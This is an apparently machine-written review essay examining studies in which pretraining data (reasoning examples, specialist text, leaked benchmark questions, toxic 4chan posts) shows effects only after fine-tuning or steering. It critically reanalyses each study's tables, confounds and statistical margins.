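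*ZGCM-1* (2026) scored 54 base checkpoints without any SFT and found that the last 1.7 trillion tokens of general pretraining had added only 2.58 points on MMLU and 1.97 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It cited the uneven returns as a reason for using a more targeted mixture in midtraining. The change may well have been sensible, but base scores alone do not measure how much those tokens contributed to results after fine-tuning.

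Base scores were much better at comparing models that were further apart. Cai and colleagues gave six base models from different developers the same Tiny-SFT. The models' base averages ranged from 55.73 to 76.67, and their order did not change after the fine-tuning. Base scores are less reliable for comparing checkpoints half a point apart, which developers often have to choose between late in a run.

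A short SFT run has a similar weakness, because the models' ranking can depend on when the run stops. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned 801-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same data for calling software functions. After 55 steps, Qwen3 led by 40.04 to 31.32 on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.62 points for every tenfold increase in training steps, against 3.33 for Qwen3. It led at every shared checkpoint from step 697 onwards and finished ahead, 48.65 to 46.26. Fine-tuning every candidate for that long takes a lot of compute, so work such as *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tries to predict coding results after SFT from the base model alone.

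## Reasoning examples added to pretraining

The experiment by Akter and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, kept the amount of training fixed, unlike the comparisons of checkpoints. They pretrained four models from scratch on one trillion tokens each and varied at most a fifth of the text. Two of the models had the same average score before fine-tuning but differed by about four points after it. The researchers called this a latent effect.

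All four models have 8 billion parameters. The baseline trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, Akter and colleagues replaced part of this corpus with reasoning data, meaning questions paired with worked answers. They drew on two sets:

- The large set has 336 billion tokens, of which 56% are mathematics, 17% code and the rest science and general topics. It ranges from simple questions to long dialogues, its quality is uneven, and its answers average about 550 tokens.
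- The small set has 1.2 million examples, 71% of them mathematics. Strong language models wrote the answers, which work through each problem at length and average more than 10,000 tokens.

The small-set and large-set models each got one set, and the combined model got both.

Reasoning data made up 20% of the pretraining mixture. According to the first version of the paper, this mixture was used for the whole run, but according to a third-party summary of the version that Akter and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, it was used only for the last 400 billion tokens. If so, each of the three models would have trained on 80 billion tokens of reasoning data, with the small set repeated to reach that total.

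The team then fine-tuned each model on 4.8 million reasoning examples. In the main comparison, these came from the small set, so fine-tuning must have repeated that set about four times.

### The same average before fine-tuning

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
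| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The claim of a latent effect rests on the last two rows. If A is the combined model and B the large-set model, the gaps are:

G₀ = 64.07 − 64.09 = −0.02

G₁ = 50.95 − 46.70 = +4.25

A developer who compared the base models would have concluded that the small set added nothing to the large one. In the other comparisons, the effects grew after SFT. For example, the small-set model led the baseline by 2.28 points before SFT and 7.41 after.

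All the averages fall after SFT because the tests became harder. Akter and colleagues tested the base models on common sense, reading, mathematics, academic knowledge and simple programming. For the fine-tuned models, they dropped the common-sense, reading and simple programming tests and added competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), harder programming (LiveCodeBench) and instruction following (IFEval). Subtracting G₀ from G₁ would therefore mix two scales.

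Four benchmarks appear at both stages, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the combined model's lead over the large-set model on each:

| Benchmark | Gap before SFT | Gap after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +2.43 | +1.79 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | −8.80 | +3.35 |
| MMLU | −0.45 | +2.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.67 | +2.09 |
| Average | −1.54 | +2.39 |

The effect remains on these four benchmarks, but the lead after SFT is smaller than the headline 4.25 points. MMLU and MMLU-Pro best fit the definition of a latent effect, because their gaps grow from around zero to just over two points. The small set helped slightly on GSM8K at both stages. The gap on MATH-500 changed sign, which accounts for most of the change in the average. Even on these four benchmarks, the testing conditions differed, because the team used different evaluation software for base and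 fine-tuned models.

MATH-500 is also the reason the base average looked flat. Before SFT, the combined model led on all four programming tests by 1.4 to 3.5 points, but an 8.80-point deficit on MATH-500 cancelled this out. On the other 11 base tests, it led by an average of 1.34 points. A developer who looked at the individual scores would have had some reason to keep the small set, at least for code.

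Akter and colleagues do not explain the drop on MATH-500. The base model may have learned to write long solutions from the very long ones in its training data, and so failed to reach a final answer within the length limit. If so, the low score reflects the test more than the model's mathematical ability.

How the scores are averaged matters less. The published figures are averages of four subject averages, so LiveCodeBench, the only programming test after SFT, counts for a quarter of the total. If every benchmark counts equally, G₁ falls from 4.25 to 3.86 and G₀ rises from −0.02 to 0.49, so the effect still looks much larger after SFT than before.

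It is harder to say how much of the difference could be due to chance. Akter and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models 16 times on AIME and four times on the other tests, which averages out randomness in the models' answers. However, they report no repeated pretraining runs, so it is unknown how much two models trained on the same corpus would differ. Experiments with much smaller models are easier to repeat. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, which used models of 70 to 410 million parameters, averages its results over five random seeds for each SFT dataset.

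The combined model led on all nine tests after SFT, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all nine results come from the same pair of models. According to the summary of the ICLR version, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters showed the same trends.

### A gain on MMLU, or a smaller loss?

The small-set model and the baseline also scored about the same on MMLU, a shared benchmark, before SFT but very differently after it. The baseline fell from 61.67 to 52.14, while the small-set model rose from 61.45 to 62.90. The small-set model went from 0.22 points behind to 10.76 points ahead, which looks like a very large latent effect.

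SFT raised the small-set model's score by only 1.45 points, while it lowered the baseline's by 9.53. Nearly nine tenths of the change in the gap between them therefore came from the baseline getting worse. If the small set helped, it mostly did so by preventing a drop in score during fine-tuning.

The baseline may have forgotten some of its academic knowledge while training on long mathematics solutions, or it may have kept the knowledge but failed to give an answer. Unlike a base model scored on probabilities, a fine-tuned reasoning model has to write out a solution and end with a choice.

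The GPQA-Diamond scores suggest that missing answers were at least part of the problem. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average, but after SFT the baseline scored 15.91% and the small-set model 8.46%. A model that always chose an option would be unlikely to score so low, so many replies probably ended without a readable answer. Since the small-set model did worse than the baseline, early training on long answers evidently did not prevent this problem on every test.

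More SFT on the same data also raised the baseline's average over MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond from 35.83 to 40.69. One would expect this rise if the baseline was still learning to finish its answers, whereas simple forgetting should have lowered the average further. This evidence is not conclusive either, because a large improvement on GPQA-Diamond alone could have produced the rise. Testing the fine-tuned baseline on MMLU by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer choices would show more directly whether it still had the knowledge.

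### Trying to catch up with more fine-tuning

Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's SFT on the small set to test whether longer fine-tuning could make up for the lack of reasoning data in pretraining. The baseline's average rose from 29.92 to 34.01, still 3.32 points below the small-set model's average after ordinary SFT.

In the first version of the paper, Akter and colleagues report a gain of 7.39 points from doubling, measured against a baseline score of 26.62 that appears to be an average over three SFT datasets. On the project's web page, they give the gain as 4.09 points, which matches a comparison with the baseline fine-tuned on the small set alone.

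They conclude that SFT cannot compensate for a weak foundation. The scores by subject give a more mixed picture:

| Subject | Baseline, doubled SFT | Small-set model, ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.05 | 50.52 |
| Science and academic knowledge | 40.69 | 40.00 |
| Code | 14.60 | 24.76 |
| Instruction following | 32.70 | 34.06 |

The baseline caught up in science and came fairly close in mathematics and instruction following. About three quarters of the remaining gap comes from code, which was measured only with LiveCodeBench.

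The two models also saw different amounts of reasoning data. Answers average over 10,000 tokens, so one SFT run on the small set covers roughly 50 billion tokens. The baseline's doubled run covered about 100 billion, while the small-set model saw at least 80 billion in pretraining plus one ordinary SFT run. A second doubling might have let the baseline catch up, but the team did not try one. The experiment shows that doubling the SFT was not enough, but not that no amount would be.

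Adding more SFT data can also be useless. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the large-set model on the large set, then repeated this with twice as much of that data. The model's average score rose only from 32.84 to 32.99, and its mathematics score fell by 4.92 points. This agrees with the mathematical model of Javanmard and colleagues, in which too large an SFT dataset can dilute what the model learned in pretraining.

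The team also trained two of the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. Afterward, the baseline averaged 37.92 over eight benchmarks and the combined model averaged 56.66, a gap of 18.74 points. Akter and colleagues write that the gap continued to widen at this stage. However, their scores for the same benchmarks before reinforcement learning average 36.14 and 56.93, a gap of 20.79 points, so the advantage shrank slightly. They did not apply reinforcement learning to the large-set model, so it is unknown whether the 4.25-point latent effect would have persisted.

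### The fine-tuning examples were already in the pretraining data

Another weakness of the main comparison is that the small set was both added to pretraining and used for SFT. The combined model had therefore already trained on some of the SFT examples before fine-tuning, while the large-set model had not. The 4.25-point difference could come from the quality of the added examples, as Akter and colleagues argue, or from extra training on the fine-tuning data.

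A rough calculation suggests that pretraining added little extra practice. If the team sampled evenly from the two sets combined, pretraining covered between a quarter and just over half of the small set, once. SFT then went through the whole set about four times. Four additional SFT passes improved the baseline by 4.09 points, and it would be surprising if half a pass during pretraining added as much through practice alone. But the paper does not give the exact sampling rates, and the team may have repeated the small set more often.

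Akter and colleagues regard the overlap as beneficial. They point out that the small-set model, which trained on the same examples at both stages, did much better than the baseline, which used them only in SFT. That comparison can't show whether the overlap itself helped, because the baseline had no dedicated reasoning data in pretraining. A cleaner test would be to split the small set in half, add one half to pretraining, and fine-tune copies of the resulting model on each half. If the benefit depended on repetition, it would be larger for the copy trained on the same half twice.

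Some of their other results suggest that overlap is not the main thing that makes SFT effective. They fine-tuned the large-set model on only those large-set examples whose answers exceeded 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the set. Its average was 42.66, compared with 32.84 after SFT on the full large set. In both cases, the fine-tuning data could already have appeared in the model's pretraining data, so the difference must have another cause, most likely the longer answers. SFT on the small set, which was new to this model, gave a higher average still, 46.70.

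The apparent size of the pretraining effect also depended on the SFT data. After SFT on the small set, the three models with reasoning data scored an average of 15.07 points above the baseline. After SFT on the large set or on both sets together, their lead works out to roughly 6.4 points. In each case, at least two of the three models had already trained on some of the SFT data, so overlap alone does not explain the difference.

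### Repeating the fine-tuning data on purpose

A developer with a small body of specialist text would normally save it for fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues at the data company DatologyAI, 2026) directly tested whether the developer should also mix it into pretraining.

The researchers used three specialist sets of about 300 million tokens each, on chemistry, mathematical proofs and music. The music set was mostly tunes written in a text notation. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text, with one of the specialist sets making up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total. At 5%, pretraining repeated the specialist set about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist set and measured its loss on specialist text held out of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

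This design deals with an objection to the catch-up test. Baek and colleagues did not fix the number of passes in fine-tuning. They let each model continue for as long as its loss on the held-out text kept falling, and tuned the learning rate as well. The models without specialist text in pretraining thus got as much fine-tuning as they could use, and they still did worse:

| Specialist text | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
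|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

The third column shows the factor by which specialist text reduced the pretraining tokens needed to match the best result without it. The last column compares the 1-billion-parameter models with a model three times the size that had no specialist text in pretraining. On proofs, the smaller model did better. Reductions in loss of only 1% or 2% came with accuracy gains of up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics questions and up to 4 points on music theory.

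Baek and colleagues attribute the advantage to reduced overfitting. It did not come from memorising the fine-tuning examples, since the tests used other text. Fine-tuning used only specialist text, and after about five passes the models began to fit those particular examples at the expense of new ones. Mixing specialist text with general text during pretraining slows this overfitting, so a model can benefit from many more repetitions. A model that has already learned much of the specialist material also needs less fine-tuning, which can stop before the model overfits.

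Replay, which mixes general text into fine-tuning, did not match the effect of including specialist text in pretraining. With 10% general text, models pretrained without the specialist text improved on music but remained well behind models that were pretrained with it and fine-tuned without replay.

Baek and colleagues describe the benefit as "surfacing only after finetuning". This is misleading for the specialist text, because the models pretrained on it already had a lower loss on it before fine-tuning, which a developer could have measured. The description fits the loss on general text better. That loss was about the same in all the base models whose pretraining data contained up to 5% specialist text, but after fine-tuning it was higher in the models first trained on specialist text during fine-tuning. Their weights had to change more, and they lost more general knowledge in the process.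 Early exposure therefore had the latent effect of reducing forgetting, which is one of the two possible explanations for the MMLU scores in the NVIDIA experiment.

The study makes it more plausible that overlap between the stages contributed to the NVIDIA result. It does not show how much, because the music and chemistry models trained on their specialist text many times during pretraining, while the combined model probably trained on only part of the small set, and only once. Baek and colleagues also did not try pretraining on one specialist set and fine-tuning on another from the same field, so they cannot separate the benefit of repeating the same examples from the benefit of learning the subject early.

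Repeating a small dataset can also do harm. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the advantage faded in longer pretraining runs and could turn into a disadvantage. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens, at 1% of the mixture, worked better. The 3-million-token set still led to overfitting at that rate. Early exposure helped most when the general text contained little similar material. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, adding translated text to pretraining reduced the loss after fine-tuning by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

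The best share of specialist text therefore depends on the length of the run. Baek and colleagues modelled the loss on held-out specialist text as the sum of two terms:

loss on held-out text = (A × T⁻ᵃ + C) + B × Tᵇ

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The part in brackets is the loss on the specialist training text, which falls as training goes on. The last term is the extra loss on new text caused by overfitting, which rises at a slowing rate because b is below 1. All the constants except A depend on the share of specialist text. With a larger share, the training loss falls faster and the overfitting grows faster.

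They then fitted a similar curve to the amount by which fine-tuning lowers the loss. Combining the two curves let them estimate the loss after fine-tuning for pretraining runs they had not yet done. They used runs of up to 120 billion tokens to predict that a 2% share of music would overtake a 5% share at around 280 billion tokens, and longer runs were consistent with this. A developer could choose a mixture the same way, but would first have to fine-tune some of the shorter runs to fit the second curve.

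## Test questions leaked into pretraining and apparently forgotten

Baek and colleagues added their specialist text to pretraining on purpose, but test questions can get in by accident because many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A benchmark score should measure how well a model handles questions it has not seen, so a model that can recall some of the answers scores too high.

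The score inflation from leaked test questions seems to disappear if pretraining continues for long enough on other text. Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning can bring some of it back.

### How the advantage fades

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted questions from seven standard benchmarks into the pretraining data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They repeated each question between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 other questions out of the data for comparison. They trained the largest model on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla scaling rule. It answered 52.1% of the unseen questions correctly, 67.6% of those it had seen four times and 95.4% of those it had seen 144 times.

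Longer training shrank the model's advantage on leaked questions. In one run with a 124-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only in an early stretch and then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model had no advantage left, even on questions repeated 144 times. They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining run removed 87% of that gain. Complete forgetting required new text, since the small model never fully lost its advantage when it cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead.

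Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, the share of an old update that remains in the weights after n steps is:

remaining share = (1 − γλ)ⁿ

For example, if γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate the minimum forgetting in larger runs. They concluded that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They acknowledged that an old update can still matter after its direct contribution to the weights has decayed, because it affected later training.

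*Hubble* (2025) reports a similar rise and decay for passages and test items inserted 256 times, and weaker memorisation when they were inserted early in the run. But Bordt and colleagues tested only base models, by comparing the probabilities of candidate answers. They showed that the gap can return to zero before fine-tuning, but not whether it stays there afterwards.

### Memorising an answer and exploiting it

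Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, had already measured both gaps in BERT, an older type of language model that fills in hidden words. They pretrained it on Wikipedia mixed with many copies of SST-5, a set of sentences with sentiment labels on a five-point scale. The mixture included one half of the test sentences with their labels and left out the other half. Magar and Schwartz then fine-tuned the model on the task and defined two quantities:

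- Memorisation is how much better the base model fills in the labels of seen sentences than those of unseen ones.
- Exploitation is how much better the fine-tuned model classifies seen sentences than unseen ones.

These correspond to G₀ and G₁, except that they compare one model on two sets of questions rather than two models on the same set.

Neither memorisation nor exploitation guaranteed the other. With 600 million tokens of Wikipedia in the mixture, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation was below 1. When the leaked sentences came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and was higher than memorisation. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model had "implicit" memories of the labels that the fill-in test could not detect. When the leak came last, exploitation disappeared but memorisation stayed fairly high. The falling learning rate partly explains this,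 since both quantities rose for late leaks when the rate was constant.

Exploitation also depended on the random seed used in fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were among the three worst on unseen sentences. The models were small, and most of the experiments used 100 copies of the task data, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. The most relevant result here is that the early leak had a larger effect after fine-tuning than one would expect from the base model.

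### Five copies in 25 billion tokens

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, looked for the same pattern in newer models and harder tasks. They started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 base models with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pretraining each model on 25 billion tokens, about 60% web text, 26% mathematics and 15% code.

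Each model had two versions, one contaminated and one clean. For the contaminated version, five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python programming tasks), were scattered through the first 2 billion training tokens. The clean version got the same kind of mixture without the test questions. Both versions then trained on about another 23 billion tokens, all clean, before pretraining ended.

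Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both copies on the training questions of the same benchmarks, which did not include the leaked test questions. They used SFT on worked solutions in one version and GRPO, with 16 sampled answers per question, in the other. For mathematics, they rewarded both correct final answers and the right answer format.

On GSM8K, the contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B model outscored its clean copy while training on the leaked questions, then fell back to the same level. The jump on MBPP was larger but also faded. By the end of pretraining, the gaps between the contaminated and clean copies of the four models were small and inconsistent. After fine-tuning, the contaminated copy led by more than 2 points in every reported case except the smallest Qwen2.5 model after SFT on GSM8K. That same model had the largest lead, 4 points, presumably after GRPO. In all the other models,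 SFT produced a larger gap than GRPO did.

The contaminated model's lead on GSM8K could reflect real skill rather than inflation, since the leaked questions came with good solutions that might have taught it some mathematics. Kocyigit and Yildirim therefore tested both copies on two benchmarks they had not leaked: GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and HumanEval, another set of Python tasks.

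| Stage | Lead of the contaminated copy on GSM8K and MBPP | Lead on GSMPlus and HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Near zero | Near zero |
| After SFT | Over 2 points, with one exception | Almost unchanged |
| After GRPO | Over 2 points | Positive but smaller |

The lead after SFT was therefore mostly inflation. After GRPO, some of the lead carried over to questions the model had not seen. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect this happened because the leaked text was high quality and used exactly the same prompt as the tests. GSMPlus is not an ideal control, because a memorised solution to a GSM8K question may still help with an altered version of it. HumanEval does not have this problem.

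They also subtracted the lead on GSMPlus from the lead on GSM8K to measure how much of the advantage was specific to the leaked questions. This difference grew with model size after SFT and shrank after GRPO, in one case to below zero. They tested only two sizes in each model family, so these trends are a weak basis for predicting what larger models would do.

### How certain are gaps of 2 to 4 points?

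The gaps are small for tests of this size. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate the margin of error at 95% confidence as:

margin = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is a model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. If both copies answer about half the questions correctly, the margin is 3.8 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and 6.2 points on MBPP, which has 500 tasks. Chance could therefore produce a single gap of 2 or 3 points.

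The formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions, so it probably overstates one source of error. It omits another, the variation between training runs.

The best evidence for the effect is that, after GRPO, the contaminated copy scored higher on GSM8K in all four pairs. By chance alone, this would happen about once in 16 tries. The result is suggestive, and a few repeated runs of the smallest model would help to settle it.

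The design also limits how far the result applies. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued training finished base models instead of pretraining from scratch, and they used a small fixed learning rate, at which weight decay removes old updates slowly. A leak early in a full run, followed by trillions of tokens at higher learning rates, might leave less for fine-tuning to recover. The fine-tuning data matters too. Training on GSM8K's own training questions teaches a model to handle the kind of question that leaked, whereas ordinary chat data might not bring the leaked answers back.

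### When more copies leak

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided the problem of extended training by pretraining models from scratch, though their models were much smaller, with 34 to 344 million parameters. They mixed copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions, evenly into educational web text. The number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162, and at the maximum they made up nearly two thirds of the largest model's training data.

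Models with up to 10 copies of the test problems in their pretraining data solved hardly any more of them than clean models did, while models with about 100 copies solved almost all of them. This was pure recall, since the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones on problems with changed wording or numbers.

Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the MATH training problems and measured the loss on the test solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the loss in models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, had no effect at 10 copies and raised the loss above that. On altered problems, which no model had seen, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models apparently got better at mathematics but forgot solutions they had memorised, and their loss on the test set rose because they had memorised more of it than the other models.

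This result conflicts with Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment on how SFT changes the gap between contaminated and clean models, at least at 10 copies. A latent effect requires SFT to help the contaminated model more than the clean one. In their experiment, SFT improved the clean models at 10 copies but left the contaminated ones unchanged, so the contaminated models' advantage shrank. Five copies are in the range where SFT helps, but that alone doesn't show that it helps contaminated models more.

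Several differences could account for this. Schaeffer and colleagues spread the leak over the whole run, so their models had no long clean period in which the advantage could fade. The advantage was still visible and could shrink, whereas one that has already faded can only stay hidden or return. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss on one exact solution, which can get worse even as a model becomes more likely to reach the right answer with different wording. Their models trained without the leak could solve almost no MATH problems, so a model that half-remembered a solution had little reasoning ability to combine with that memory.

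The studies agree that training on fresh text weakens the effect of leaked test questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for up to 16 times longer on new data, the loss on the test set fell in clean models and rose in contaminated ones. The studies also agree that a small leak may not show up in a base model's accuracy.

### Traces that survive post-training

A leaked text can leave a trace in a model's probabilities without changing any of its answers. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tracked such traces through a complete post-training process. They repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B but replaced some of the text with documents they supplied, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. They compared the resulting model with the released one, which was trained on the same data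 in the same order except for the replaced text.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into training. For documents inserted once, training raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to the untrained partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Banaei and colleagues then applied the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to both models:

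| After | Average effect per token | Chance of ranking a trained document above an untrained one |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0.0221 | 76.7% |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 73.1% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 69.7% |

Ordinary post-training, on data unrelated to the documents, preserved 89% of the average effect. The gap was already there before post-training and became slightly smaller, so this is not a latent effect.

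The trace also grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. It was about seven times as large for scientific papers inserted eight times as for those inserted once. Five copies of GSM8K therefore probably left a measurable trace in Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models, even though accuracy showed no sign of it.

Checkpoints from the OLMo 2 run also show that a final score can hide forgetting. Documents inserted early kept only 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted near the end kept 82%. Both groups still finished at almost the same level, because the learning rate was higher early on and the early documents' peak effect was four times as large.

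If leaked answers survive in the weights, fine-tuning might only have to restore access to them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) supports this idea with evidence that a model loses access to all old facts together, while a separate, slower process erodes each fact. Fine-tuning on similar questions could plausibly reverse the loss of access, but the study did not test leaked benchmarks.

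### A leak in Qwen2.5

A suspected leak in Qwen2.5, a widely used family of models, seems to follow the same pattern. Several groups had found that reinforcement learning improved the models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model never did so on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model.

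Wu and colleagues confirmed that random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 but gave Llama little or no improvement. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. They conclude that training with meaningless rewards led Qwen to retrieve memorised answers.

The completion test is strong evidence of a leak. It is less certain that the leak explains the gains, because long arithmetic expressions are a different task from competition problems. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from the prompt. The chat format lowered the base model's score, and reinforcement learning mostly restored it to the model's score without that format. A developer who tried both formats would have found much of the hidden performance before any fine-tuning.

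*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of retrieval inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more probable, while the text as a whole became less so. In Llama and OLMo models, both the answers and the text became less probable. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower performance on the leaked benchmarks by adjusting neurons there. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show.

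None of this work compares Qwen2.5 with a twin that was not trained on the problems, so the size of the effect is unknown. This work also raises a doubt about the Qwen2.5 half of Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. If the original models had already been trained on GSM8K, so had their supposedly clean twins, and the measured gaps would probably be too small. But Wu and colleagues did not test GSM8K or the two small models used in that experiment.

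### What a contamination audit must include

Testing only the base model can miss a leak, so auditors need to repeat their tests after post-training. They should test after SFT and after reinforcement learning separately, because the two had different effects on questions that had not leaked. If the budget allows, the most direct way to measure how much the leak raised scores is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that was pretrained without the leaked questions and fine-tuned the same way.

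A model can score high on the original questions through either recall or ability, so every test on them needs a counterpart on new or altered questions. Auditors can also vary how randomly the model picks its tokens. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, more random sampling halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

Tests based on probabilities can detect traces that accuracy misses, but they need to compare suspected documents with similar unseen ones. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scientific papers that neither model had trained on became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the altered model had trained on other scientific papers. This increase was nearly twice the effect of training on a paper itself. An auditor who compared suspected papers with unseen forum posts would therefore wrongly conclude that the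 papers had leaked. With closely matched documents and the twin for reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs to detect training on a collection with 80% reliability. For single documents inserted once, they detected 3.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The search for leaked questions also has to cover the fine-tuning data. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detection methods did little better than guessing when the leak was in the reinforcement learning data. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, give a possible reason: a leak at that stage can change a model's answers without making the leaked text more probable.

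Outsiders without the training data or a twin model can still try Wu and colleagues' completion test. A high completion rate on an old benchmark combined with a rate near zero on a new one is good evidence of a leak. A low rate on both does not rule out a leak, because a model may be unable to recite a question and still have an advantage on it after fine-tuning.

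## Toxic text that makes a model easier to detoxify

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding toxic text (insults, slurs and other abuse) to pretraining data made base models more toxic. After several kinds of detoxification, however, the same models were less toxic than models pretrained on clean text.

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of their corpora. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) had shown that this makes models less likely to generate toxic text but worse at recognising it. Li and colleagues suspected that a model with a poor grasp of toxicity would also be harder to steer away from it.

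They trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo-1B architecture on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion, in shares of 0% to 25%, in steps of 5%. The combined data ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models with different random seeds at each share.

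To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished texts meant to draw toxic continuations from a model. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

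The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose to 20%. The model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 49.50 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.40 for the clean model. A developer choosing between the two corpora by these scores would have rejected the one with 4chan data.

### Correcting the model while it runs

The main results come from two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. One is prompting, which here means adding an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. The other is activation steering, which alters the model's activations as it writes. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention:

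1. They train a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in every layer that gather information from earlier tokens, to separate toxic text from harmless text.
2. They pick the 30 heads that represent toxicity best.
3. As the model writes each token, they shift the activations of those heads away from toxicity. A strength setting controls the size of the shift.

Li and colleagues call both methods post-training. Neither is post-training in the sense used here, because neither trains the model any further.

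The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a correction damages the model's general ability.

| Correction | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
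| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before correction but less toxic after any of the corrections. On ToxiGen, it was 8.10 points more toxic before correction and 20.05 points less toxic after weak steering. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, their toxicity rose but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Because Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for having the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, its advantage on that test may be slightly overstated.

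The lowest toxicity scores in the table are the least useful because they came from strong steering, which also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan model's loss on that text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so it gave each token, on average, just over half its former probability. The model may avoid toxic language partly because it writes worse in general.

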